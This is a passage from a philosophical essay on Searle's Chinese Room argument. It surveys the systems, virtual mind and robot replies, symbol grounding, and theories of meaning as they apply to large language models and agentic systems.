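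The comparison with a stomach is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that running just any program is enough for a mind, but strong AI requires the right program. Any Chinese speaker can put a new question to the room and read the reply, using a language that exists independently of the room. To get an answer about hamburgers out of a stomach, an observer would have to invent a code to fit whatever the stomach did next, so the answer would come entirely from the observer. This gives critics a principled reason to exclude stomachs, though it doesn't show that the Chinese system understands anything.

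It would be hard to prove that there really are two minds in the man's head, since the only evidence for the second is the conversation in Chinese, which Searle already granted. But Cole and Block need only the possibility of a second mind to counter his argument, and the man can't rule that out by reporting that he hasn't noticed one.

### The virtual mind reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese. The virtual mind reply is that a running program may instead create a mind distinct from the operator, the hardware and the system as a whole. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested this when Searle's paper appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the idea with characters in video games. A console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but the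 console itself isn't both clever and stupid.

The reply changes what strong AI claims. Searle attacked the claim that some program C gives understanding to everything that runs it, or ∃C ∀x (x runs C → x understands). The new claim is

∃C ∀x (x runs C → ∃y (x's running of C creates y ∧ y understands)).

In words, there is some program that creates something that understands whenever anything runs it. The thing that understands may or may not be the thing that runs the program. Searle's report that he could run C without understanding Chinese contradicts the first formula but not the second. To refute the second, he would have to show that no y exists. A program that is sure to create a mind whenever it runs is as remarkable as one that turns its operator into a Chinese speaker, so the critics are not retreating to a weaker doctrine.

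Cole argued that, if any mind understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle's. He complained that Searle never described the conversation in detail. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would have to answer questions about itself as well as about customers in restaurants. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it thinks of Mao. The replies won't give Searle's height or address, and his opinion of Mao won't affect what he hands back. He produces the replies as a typist produces someone else's letter, so his beliefs and memories are the wrong place to look for the understanding behind them.

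In 1991 Cole added a case in which a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers display one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers display another. The Chinese answerer denies knowing any Korean, and the Korean answerer denies knowing any Chinese. From this we can reason as follows:

1. If there are minds behind the answers, one of them knows Korean and the other doesn't.
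2. Nothing can both know Korean and not know it, so they are two different minds.
3. There is only one man and one system, and two different minds can't both be identical with a single thing.
4. Neither mind has a better claim than the other to be the man or the system, so neither of them is.

Cole concluded that minds in general are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, a commentary on Cole's work, Rapaport (1990) was broadly sympathetic to his arguments.

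The first step of the argument is conditional on there being a mind behind the Chinese answers. Someone who doubts that there is one has no reason to infer two when the room also answers in Korean. A novelist can write dialogue for one character who speaks Korean and another who doesn't, and nobody concludes that this creates two people who understand things. The same is true of characters in most video games. Cole's case does show that the operator and the system are poor candidates for the understander, and so that Searle was wrong to rely on the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese.

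Chalmers reached a similar view in 1996. He regarded the operator as a kind of demon who only makes the right causes follow one another, so the demon's experiences are irrelevant to the system's. He thought the room might contain two mental systems in the same physical space, because the organisation that gives rise to the Chinese experiences is quite different from that of the demon's brain. Haugeland thought Searle had confused two levels of description by asking what it would be like to *implement* a mind, when the theory concerns the mind being implemented. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who discussed the argument in a 1989 paper on computation and consciousness, wrote that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

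### Harnad's and Penrose's objections

Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply in 1989, and against virtual minds in a written debate with Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis in 1992. He took the issue to be whether the program itself can be said to understand, and thought Searle's argument withstood the usual rejoinders. He scorned virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics. The critics do add an entity, and their only evidence for it is the room's answers. That would be a serious fault in an argument for strong AI, but it is a smaller one in an objection to Searle's refutation, because someone who claims to have proved that no understanding is present has to rule out even the candidates he finds extravagant.

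Penrose, who rejects computational accounts of consciousness partly because of Gödel's theorem, objected in 2002 that the understanding would have to be "disembodied". The man's own activity would produce it without ever affecting his consciousness, which Penrose thought very implausible. He found the idea no more plausible when he imagined a room the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing.

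A mind with no physical basis would be hard to accept, but defenders of virtual minds give theirs a physical basis in the activity of the man or the Indians. Penrose's objection is really that this activity seems the wrong sort of thing to produce an understanding that the people involved know nothing about. Cole had already tried to undermine this reaction by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as receiving neurotransmitters and squirting them at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that their work produced a person who understood English, since none of them understood it, but they would be wrong. Penrose might reply that we know brains produce minds and don't know that Indians with instruction books do. But we know this about brains because we are people who have them, not because we find the mechanism plausible.

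Neither Searle nor his critics have yet met the burden of proving whether the running program creates a mind.

### Intuition and the luminous room

If Searle's conclusion doesn't follow logically from the man's ignorance, something else must make it attractive. In his 1980 response to Searle's paper, Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with in discussion with Hofstadter. He meant a story that provokes a strong reaction, which readers may mistake for the result of an argument. By 2013 he was calling the thought experiment fallacious and misleading. Block likewise said that its force depended on intuitions that certain things don't think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions.

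In Scientific American (1990), by contrast, Searle called his argument a "simple and decisive refutation" that any person could try for himself or herself. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can try the first part by imagining that she is following the rules, and she will find that the symbols still mean nothing to her. But she can't test the rest this way, because she can't learn by introspection whether something other than herself understands Chinese, and has to rely on how unlikely that seems.

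The Churchlands replied in the same issue with a thought experiment about a "luminous room". Someone in a dark room tests James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet about. No light appears, and the person wrongly concludes that the theory is false. The moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but a hand can wave it only a few times a second, whereas visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second. Steven Pinker took this to show that Searle had similarly slowed down mental computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

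The luminous room is a good reply to anyone who argues that computation can't be understanding because it doesn't look like understanding, but it doesn't support the claim that computation is understanding. Physicists have extensive evidence that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and their theory also explains why low-frequency waves are invisible. Nobody has a comparable theory that explains why following rules for symbols would amount to understanding on a large enough scale. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, but they believed that his argument relied on our ignorance of how brains and meanings work.

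People can also construct thought experiments that support the opposite conclusion, as Cole did with his conscious neurons. Paul Thagard has proposed, perhaps with some exaggeration, that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Searle's and Cole's are each persuasive mainly because of where they place the reader. Searle puts us in the position of the part that carries out the operations, while in Cole's story we already know that we are the whole system.

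### Whether speed matters

Pinker argued that slowness misleads us about a process that might in fact amount to understanding. Dennett went further in his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", arguing that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complicated it is. On this view, a fast computer could be intelligent even though a man working through the same program by hand was not.

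Maudlin disagreed, arguing that a system can be extremely slow and still meet every necessary condition for thought or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports him with an example. If extraterrestrials arrived who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't show that we had never understood our own languages. It also points out that Searle was writing about understanding, which is not the same as being quick-witted.

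Maudlin seems to have the stronger argument about understanding. Someone who takes a week to work out a Latin sentence may understand it perfectly well by the end. Even for intelligence, Dennett's criterion depends on the surroundings, so a slow thinker would count as intelligent again if its questioners and predators were equally slow.

Dennett's position also creates a problem for defenders of strong AI. A program specifies which steps to take, but not how fast to take them. If understanding requires a certain speed, then running the program isn't sufficient for understanding, and strong AI as Searle defined it is false. A computer might still understand Chinese, but because of both its program and its speed. Pinker's weaker claim avoids this problem because it leaves open whether the slow process understands.

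### A language model by hand

Language models can now hold an open conversation in Chinese, and their arithmetic gives some idea of what the man's job would involve. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and 70 billion of them is well within the usual range. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. If it uses all its parameters every time, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model of this size therefore does about 140 billion operations per token, plus some extra work that grows with the length of the text.

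A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years for each token:

140,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 4,400 years.

If the man had started when the Egyptian pyramids were being built, he would be finishing his first token about now. In eighty years he would complete less than 2% of it. Searle's story about the burnt hamburger, with a question and a short answer, comes to perhaps sixty tokens. Processing them all would take him more than 260,000 years, because the model has to process the tokens it reads as well as those it writes.

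Memorising the program would be no easier. Just reading the parameters at one a second would take him about 2,200 years. Printed a thousand to a page, they would fill 70 million pages, far more than Searle's dismissive phrase "bits of paper" suggests.

None of this refutes the thought experiment, which only requires that the man's task be possible in principle. Having him run a language model by hand even strengthens Searle's case in one respect. Searle's original man handled Chinese characters and might have guessed that they were writing. The man with the language model would mostly be multiplying and adding decimals, with no hint that they had anything to do with language. It is very hard to see how more arithmetic would teach him Chinese, so the premise that he doesn't understand it looks even safer.

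But the same numbers make his ignorance less informative about whether anything else understands Chinese. The clerk would see only a tiny fraction of the process in a lifetime, yet most readers picture him finishing within an afternoon with a large book, and they judge from this picture that there is no room for a second mind. We have never observed anything like the real process from the inside, so we have no basis for intuitions about what it could or couldn't produce. This should make us equally wary of a confident feeling that so much calculation must understand *something*.

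Speed and the number of workers are also easy to vary. Eight billion people could share the operations for a token, with fewer than eighteen each. They would finish in about eighteen seconds if nobody had to wait for anyone else's result, although in a real model later steps depend on earlier ones. In 1978 Block imagined a similar arrangement, in which the people of China telephone one another in the pattern in which neurons fire. With eight billion workers the task is no longer very slow, yet most people who thought the lone clerk's work produced no understanding will probably think the same of the crowd's. If so, slowness can't fully explain their reaction. They may doubt that people passing numbers around are the right sort of thing to form a mind, but that is a view about what minds require and needs its own defence.

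### What philosophers think

The PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers about the Chinese Room in October and November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 people, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest elsewhere but publishing in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The Chinese Room was one of sixty additional questions. Each of these went to a random sixth of the respondents, but respondents could choose to answer more. About 1,030 people answered this one.

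| Answer that respondents accepted or leaned toward | Share |
|---|---|
| Doesn't understand | 67.1% |
| Understands | 17.8% |
| Other | 14.9% |

These shares exclude people who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. Counting them lowers the first two figures to 60.0% and 16.0%. Among respondents who were randomly assigned the question, the figures are 60.1% and 16.2%, so the volunteers made little difference to the result.

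PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the question as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", without specifying whether it means the man or the system. Someone who accepts the systems reply thinks that the system understands Chinese and the man doesn't, so they could defend either answer. Some of the 67% who chose "doesn't understand" may therefore agree with Searle only about the man, which hardly anyone disputes.

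Many philosophers seem to think that the Chinese Room lacks something that a differently built machine might have. In the same survey, 39.2% of those who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it. The 39.2% is more than twice the share who said that the room understands, although the two questions didn't have exactly the same respondents.

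## How symbols could come to have meaning

If anything in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, the symbols must mean something to it. Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics implies that the rules alone can't give them meaning. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) contrasts a program, which "merely manipulates symbols", with a brain, which "attaches meaning to them". Whether a machine could also attach meaning to symbols depends on what it takes for a symbol to have meaning, which philosophers dispute.

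### Formal systems and working machines

Suppose a logician invents a rule for combining two marks, X and Y. Two Xs give an X, and any pair that includes a Y gives a Y. If X stands for "true" and Y for "false", the rule describes "and", because a statement of the form "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. If X stands for "false" and Y for "true", the same rule describes "or". Nothing in the rule favours either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Searle is clearly right about systems like this one. In his words, their symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them".

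Now suppose an engineer builds the rule into a microwave oven. One wire has a high voltage when the door is closed, another has a high voltage when someone has pressed the start button, and a circuit turns the oven on only when both voltages are high. We can still describe the circuit with "and" (the oven runs if the door is closed and someone has pressed start) or with "or" (it stays off if the door is open or nobody has pressed start), but both descriptions now state the same fact about a door and a button. Someone who took the first wire to carry information about the weather would be wrong, because the door controls its voltage.

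Searle would say that the wire is about the door only in the mind of the engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a photograph of Turing, which is still a photograph of him even if everyone who looks at it takes him for someone else. Likewise, if a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room", the sentence is about that robot even if a listener thinks it is about another one. What something is about can therefore differ from how people interpret it, so Searle can't assume that meaning always comes from an interpreter. He can fairly reply that a photograph understands nothing, so his critics need more than a simple causal link to get understanding.

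Chalmers parodied the inference from programs to running machines by arguing that following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. The parody shows that a description can lack a property that its result has. It is less effective against Searle than it looks, because a recipe specifies materials such as flour and butter, whereas a program can run on almost anything. In his 1980 paper, Searle held that a formal program's only causal power when run is "to produce the next stage of the formalism".

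Rey made the more useful objection that we can pick things out by their form even if they also have a meaning, as a printer does when he sorts words by their spelling. Similarly, a computer may respond only to the form of symbols that have meaning. So Searle's premise doesn't show that a computer's symbols are meaningless. It leaves open where their meaning could come from, and the main candidates are their links to one another and to things in the world.

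### Links between symbols

According to conceptual role theories, a symbol gets its meaning from its links to other symbols in the same system. A symbol means "hamburger" if it has the right links to the symbols for beef, buns, grills and eating. A system with such a symbol will infer from "Ann ate a hamburger" that Ann probably ate meat, and from "the hamburger was burnt" that someone left it on the grill too long.

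Schank's program SAM had very few links of this kind. In its restaurant script, a hamburger and a hot dog were both food that a customer orders and eats, and the programmers could have swapped the two symbols without changing how the script worked. On a conceptual role theory, each symbol therefore meant little more than "some kind of food". A program with far more links could give its symbols more specific meanings, and it wouldn't need neurons. Conceptual role theories challenge Searle's premise most directly, because they imply that enough syntax of the right kind is sufficient for semantics.

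Rapaport, who thinks understanding is a kind of syntax, compares the Chinese Room with the childhood of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. On Rapaport's account, Keller connected a representation of the word with a representation of the water. Both were inside her, so the connection was syntactic, like a link between two symbols in a program. This is a good description of what happened in her head, but it doesn't show that the internal link was enough to give the word its meaning. Water caused the feeling on her hand, and if it hadn't, it's hard to see why the word would have meant water to her.

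Hilary Putnam sharpened this difficulty by imagining a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have reasoned about "water" in the same way, although they were talking about different liquids. If so, conceptual role can't determine what a word refers to. Block responded in 1986 by combining the two approaches. He proposed that meaning has one part inside the head and another that relates it to the world. On this view, a closed room could give its symbols only part of their meaning.

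### Links to things

According to causal theories, a symbol means "hamburger" because of its causal connection with hamburgers. The simplest version is that a symbol means whatever causes it, but this makes mistakes impossible. Suppose a bean burger in dim light also causes the symbol. The symbol would then mean "hamburger or bean burger in dim light", and a person who took the bean burger for a hamburger would be right.

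Fodor, who helped to develop the computational theory of mind, dealt with this by asking which causal links depend on which. His account of why the symbol means "hamburger" has three conditions:

1. Hamburgers cause the symbol.
2. Other things, such as bean burgers, sometimes cause it too.
3. The other things cause it only because hamburgers do, while hamburgers would still cause it if the other things didn't.

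A bean burger triggers the symbol because it looks like a hamburger. If hamburgers stopped triggering the symbol, bean burgers would stop too. But someone who learned to tell the two apart would still recognise hamburgers.

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan explained meaning through history instead. In Millikan's theory, a sign's meaning depends on how it helped its users in the past. Bees that follow another bee's dance find nectar when the dance corresponds to where the nectar is. Dances have survived because of these successes, so a dance represents the location of nectar even when it sends the other bees to the wrong place. Similarly, a creature's inner state could mean "hamburger" because it has guided the creature to hamburgers, even if a bean burger triggers it today.

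Dretske thought that natural selection and learning produce states with genuine content. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, because we do the adding with their help. On his account, the states of most machines lack genuine content because they have the wrong origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares them to counterfeit money, which can look perfect. A "Swampman", a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, would talk just as the person does. But its states would also lack content, because it would have no history of selection or learning.

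The Swampman would presumably deny that his thoughts have no content, and many people find the claim hard to believe. But historical theories have an advantage over Searle's view as an account of machines, because they explain what a machine lacks and how it could get it. Under Dretske's theory, a computer that learned to recognise hamburgers might have states that mean "hamburger", if training preserved those states because they tracked hamburgers. Under Fodor's, the computer would need the right pattern of causes but no particular past. The program would not be enough by itself under either theory, since the same program could run in a sealed room that no hamburger had ever affected.

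### The robot reply

The robot reply applies this approach to the Chinese Room. Its supporters suggest putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Such a robot could learn about hamburgers as a child does, by looking at them and handling them. The underlying view of language, as the Mind Project's teaching materials illustrate it, is that a person's word "pig" means nothing unless it has some causal connection to real pigs.

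Searle pointed out that the robot reply concedes that thinking isn't only manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He was right, and anyone who needs the robot's body to explain its understanding has given up strong AI as he defined it. He also argued that the robot would understand no more than Schank's computer. Suppose he is in a room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its legs, but nobody has told him this. All he gets from the camera is more symbols, so he still has no idea what any of them mean.

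Searle's reply again relies on the man's ignorance, but the man may be the wrong place to look for understanding. If we asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might mention an old friend across the street, while the man would mention the walls of his room. Harnad also objected that a camera turns light into signals, which no one can do by following a rule book. If the man works only on the signals, he isn't doing everything the robot does, and if he looks through the lens himself, he sees the hamburger. Searle could make the man take over the whole original system by having him memorise the rules, but the man can't take over a robot's sensors that way.

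In his 1980 commentary, Fodor agreed that running a program isn't sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world, and that connections passing through a man in the robot's head were obviously the wrong ones. In his view, Searle had shown that one arrangement failed and concluded that every arrangement would. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

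Searle replied that we could connect the symbol for egg foo yung to egg foo yung in any way we liked without enabling the man to interpret it. If the connection is only a fact about what causes the symbol, he can't learn the symbol's meaning from it. If the connection does teach him the meaning, his understanding is explained by something else it produces in him, such as a visual experience or a belief.

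Fodor did need to explain which connections are the right ones, and he spent much of the next two decades on it. But the dilemma assumes that a symbol has a meaning for someone only if he can interpret it, and causal theories deny this. Most people can talk about aspirin without knowing what connects the word to the drug. Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning. Searle would not have accepted that these are so easily separated, because he thought that only states that are at least potentially conscious have meaning of their own. If he was right, no causal account that leaves out consciousness will be enough. But he needs a separate argument for that view, because the robot example doesn't provide one.

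In 1991 Fodor argued instead that the man isn't running the program, because in a real computer one symbol directly causes the next, with nobody in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. Fodor's argument does seem strained, since a person who does long division by hand has surely carried out the procedure.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad turned these worries into a problem for engineers and psychologists. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system rather than borrowed from the people who interpret it. Someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up the word for hamburger, but would find only more Chinese words. Looking those up would lead to still others, and eventually back to words already looked up, without revealing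 what any of them meant.

Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but they already knew another language and what the world is like. In Harnad's harder version, someone without this advantage must learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. He thought a purely symbolic computer was in this position.

Harnad's remedy was to tie some of the symbols to perception, in stages. When we look at a horse, our senses produce a pattern that resembles it, which Harnad called an *iconic representation*. We can use these patterns to compare one thing with another. With experience we learn which features of the patterns distinguish horses from other things, and a *categorical representation* keeps only those features. The name "horse" attaches to the categorical representation, so its connection to horses doesn't depend on other symbols. Harnad suggested that a neural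 network could learn the features.

Once a system has some grounded names, it can build others from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then probably recognise the first zebra she sees. The dictionary therefore becomes useful once a few of its words have meaning. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, with arrows from the words in a definition to the word it defines, and looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others from their definitions. That set was about 1% of the dictionary.

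This makes the problem look much more manageable than the circular dictionary did, although a definition of "promise" or "justice" conveys less than a definition of "zebra". Harnad doesn't think grounding is all there is to meaning. By 2012 he was arguing that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding. He therefore agrees with Searle about what could be missing, but he has given a definite account of what a machine would need to use words about things competently.

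### The octopus

Language models seem to have learned from something like Harnad's dictionary, only much larger. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning. They defined *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language:

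M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. Each member of M pairs an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent, such as a wish to have a particular window open. Bender and Koller also recognised a conventional meaning that stays the same across occasions, which listeners combine with what they know about the speaker's situation.

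They illustrated the argument with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works well enough for small talk.
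4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may get away with a reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" because A reads a meaning into it.
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has never connected these words with things, so it can't help.

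Bender and Koller's conclusion depends more on their definitions than on the bear example. The octopus has observed many expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them. In their view, it therefore has no data from which to learn how the two are related, however clever it is and however many messages it intercepts.

The story also contains a prediction about performance, which has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave a request like A's to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. Current models readily explain what to do about a bear, so text can supply much more practical help than the story suggests. O might still have failed, though, because it had only heard two people chat, whereas the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks.

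The definitions don't settle what can be learned from form either, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. From a table of the distances between a hundred cities, all with invented names, you could draw a map of where the cities lie relative to one another. You couldn't tell whether the map was mirrored, and without an atlas you wouldn't know which country it showed. Similarly, the pattern of words in a text may reveal a good deal about how things are arranged without showing which things they are. A few connections between words and the world might then be enough to settle what the other words refer to, as they are with Harnad's dictionary.

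### Language models and conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected Bender and Koller's conception of meaning. People understand many words that refer to nothing, or to nothing anyone could point at, so reference can't be all there is to meaning. They thought that conceptual role accounts for much of the rest, and that whether a model grasps meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that the model learned by predicting text doesn't settle this.

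Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how such relations arise. A language model gives each sequence of words a probability, which it works out one word at a time:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves words that occur in similar contexts closer together. The model also adjusts a word's representation to its surroundings, so "play" has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

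A model can better predict what follows "the customer sent back the hamburger because it was" if its representation of "hamburger" has suitable links to cooking, customers and complaints. SAM mostly lacked such links. Experiments on models' internal states can test whether they really have them. If they do, a conceptual role theorist has good reason to say that their words mean something. Putnam's problem would remain, since these links can't determine which of two very similar liquids the word "water" refers to.

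### Words that already refer

Under causal theories, a model that has never come across a hamburger might still be able to refer to one, since most people refer to many things they have never come across. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of a chain of uses that goes back to when the person received it. A student may know nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except a false claim about what he proved. She still refers to Peano when she repeats it, because she got the name from people who were already using it for him. Similarly, Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell them apart.

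Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argued that models learn from more than bare form, because the words in their training text have a history of use that connects them with things. If reference passes from speaker to speaker, it may also pass to a model. Bender and Koller's octopus is then less isolated than it seems, because the messages in the cable come from people who have handled coconuts.

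Referring to something takes more than a connection with it. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him. A photocopier does have a connection with the people named in the documents it copies, but nobody thinks it refers to them. Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Otherwise, someone who named his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he liked the sound would be talking about the emperor. If a model has no intentions, it may be closer to the photocopier, but deciding whether it has any is about as hard as deciding whether it means anything.

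Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested the comparison with copying in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). The words in a library's books get their meaning from the people who wrote them, and perhaps a model's words do too. Lederman and Mahowald thought this view had difficulty with names that a model makes up for new things and goes on using. Nobody who wrote the training text used the name for that thing, so its reference can't come from that text. A defender of the library view could say that it comes from the user, who asked for the name and adopts it. This is plausible when a person is following the conversation, but less so when nobody is.

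Even if the argument from inherited reference succeeds, it does not show that a model understands its words. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms although he knew almost nothing about them. A model's words could likewise refer to hamburgers without the model understanding much, so Searle's opponents would still need conceptual role or something else to explain understanding.

Historical theories offer another way that a model's states could have meaning. Training strengthens whatever helps a model predict the next word, so one could say that its states have the function of tracking words rather than things. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answered in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that further training with human feedback can change this. If people reward a model for true answers, its states survive partly because they correspond to the world, which is the kind of history that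 Dretske and Millikan required for meaning.

Schüle doubts that such training makes much difference, because it mainly adjusts the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged. He cites Mollo and Millière for the opposite view. But on a historical theory, two physically identical states can differ in content, as a person's and the Swampman's do. How much training changes the representations therefore matters less than why it keeps them. A harder question for Mollo and Millière is how often the people giving feedback reward an answer because it is true rather than because it sounds true.

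### Meaning as a human practice

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) thinks most participants in this debate look for meaning in the wrong place. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that meaning depends on the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that the hamburger is burnt takes on a commitment. Others can ask why she thinks so, hold her to what follows from it, and trust her less if she turns out to be wrong. As in a conceptual role theory, inferences matter, but for Brandom they belong to a community whose members keep track of one another's commitments.

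In Fenoglio's view, a language model produces sentences without taking on any commitments. People decide whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output matters only if they take it up. He attributes this to the model's position rather than its abilities, so no test result could show that a model had begun to take on commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in a position to do so.

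This explains well why we blame a company or a user, and not the chatbot, for a false statement, but it is less convincing as a theory of what words mean. Suppose one program sends another a message that an invoice is in a certain folder, and the second program looks there. Even if no person ever reads the message, it is either right or wrong about where the invoice is, and the second program succeeds only if it is right. Fenoglio could reply that finding the invoice counts as success only because people want invoices found. That is true of almost any tool, but it doesn't follow that those people determine which folder the message is about.

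### Images, tools and action

Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn from form alone, and they allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that also connects language with something else. Many models now learn from images as well as text. Many also act. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. An agentic language model can browse the web, run code or work with other programs. The theories disagree about what these additions change:

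| Account of meaning | Learning from images | Using tools and acting |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Adds links between words and visual features | Adds links between words, plans and results |
| Fodor's causal theory | Connects words to things through cameras, without a person's description | Lets things outside affect the model's symbols while it works |
| Dretske's and Millikan's historical theories | Helps if training keeps states because they track things | Helps if training rewards actions that succeed |
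| Harnad's grounding | Supplies sensory patterns from which to learn categories | Brings the model closer to the robot he had in mind, especially if it has a body |
| Fenoglio | Changes nothing | Changes nothing unless the model can answer for what it does |
| Searle | Adds more symbols | Adds more symbols |

Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can refer to things without the model having images or a body, and that having either isn't enough to make them refer. A system trained only to predict a camera's next picture could have states that function only to track patterns of pixels, just as a text model's states may track only words. However, a photograph of a hamburger depends on the hamburger in a way that a written description doesn't, because a writer can describe a hamburger that never existed.

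Tools make a clearer difference. When a model writes a command that opens a file called "menu", its next steps depend on what is in the file. This is enough for the name to designate the file in Newell and Simon's sense, without a user interpreting it. Files are an easy case because they exist inside computers, but a model that orders a hamburger through a restaurant's website can cause someone to cook one, and may be told if the order is wrong. To get the kind of history that Dretske wanted, the model would also have to learn from such results. Reinforcement learning can provide this history by strengthening the behaviour that led to success.

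It is less clear whether the connection belongs to the language model or to the whole system. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, an agentic model consists of the language model and a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model, operates the tools and passes back the results. The language model never interacts with the website directly. It gets the restaurant's reply in the same form as any other text, much as the man in the robot's head gets symbols from the camera. A supporter of the robot reply will say that the whole system refers to the hamburger, and that asking about the language model alone repeats the mistake of asking about the man.

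Searle would still object that every part of the arrangement receives only symbols. But when a person looks at a hamburger, the optic nerve delivers only electrical pulses to the brain, and no neuron understands what they represent. If the person can see the hamburger anyway, Searle has to explain what the brain does with these pulses that a computer couldn't do by running a program.

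## Whether a running program could have the causal powers of a brain

Searle argued that the brain does something biological with its nerve pulses. In 1980, he compared understanding with lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemical processes, and wrote that nobody would expect to get milk or sugar by running a computer simulation of them. He thought a program couldn't have the brain's powers because programs are purely formal. Critics reply that only a written program is purely formal, and that running one is as much a physical process as what happens in a brain.

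### Programs on the page and programs that run

Chalmers's parody about cakes follows Searle's 1984 argument line by line:

| Searle | Chalmers's parody |
|---|---|
| Programs are syntactic. | Recipes are syntactic. |
| Minds have semantics. | Cakes are crumbly. |
| Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. | Syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness. |
| So running a program isn't sufficient for a mind. | So following a recipe isn't sufficient for a cake. |

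The parody has true premises and a false conclusion, so it isn't safe to argue this way from a written program to a working machine.

Searle could repair the argument, however. In a 2010 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that "same implemented program" picks out a class of machines without regard to their physical make-up. This suggests a version that is about running programs from the start:

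1. If running program C is sufficient for understanding, then everything that runs C understands.
2. Things that run C can consist of transistors, water pipes or people, and all they need to have in common is that they go through the steps of C.
3. So if running C is sufficient for understanding, going through the steps must be sufficient, whatever the machine consists of.
4. Going through the steps has no power except to bring about the next step, and this isn't sufficient for understanding.
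5. Therefore running C isn't sufficient for understanding.

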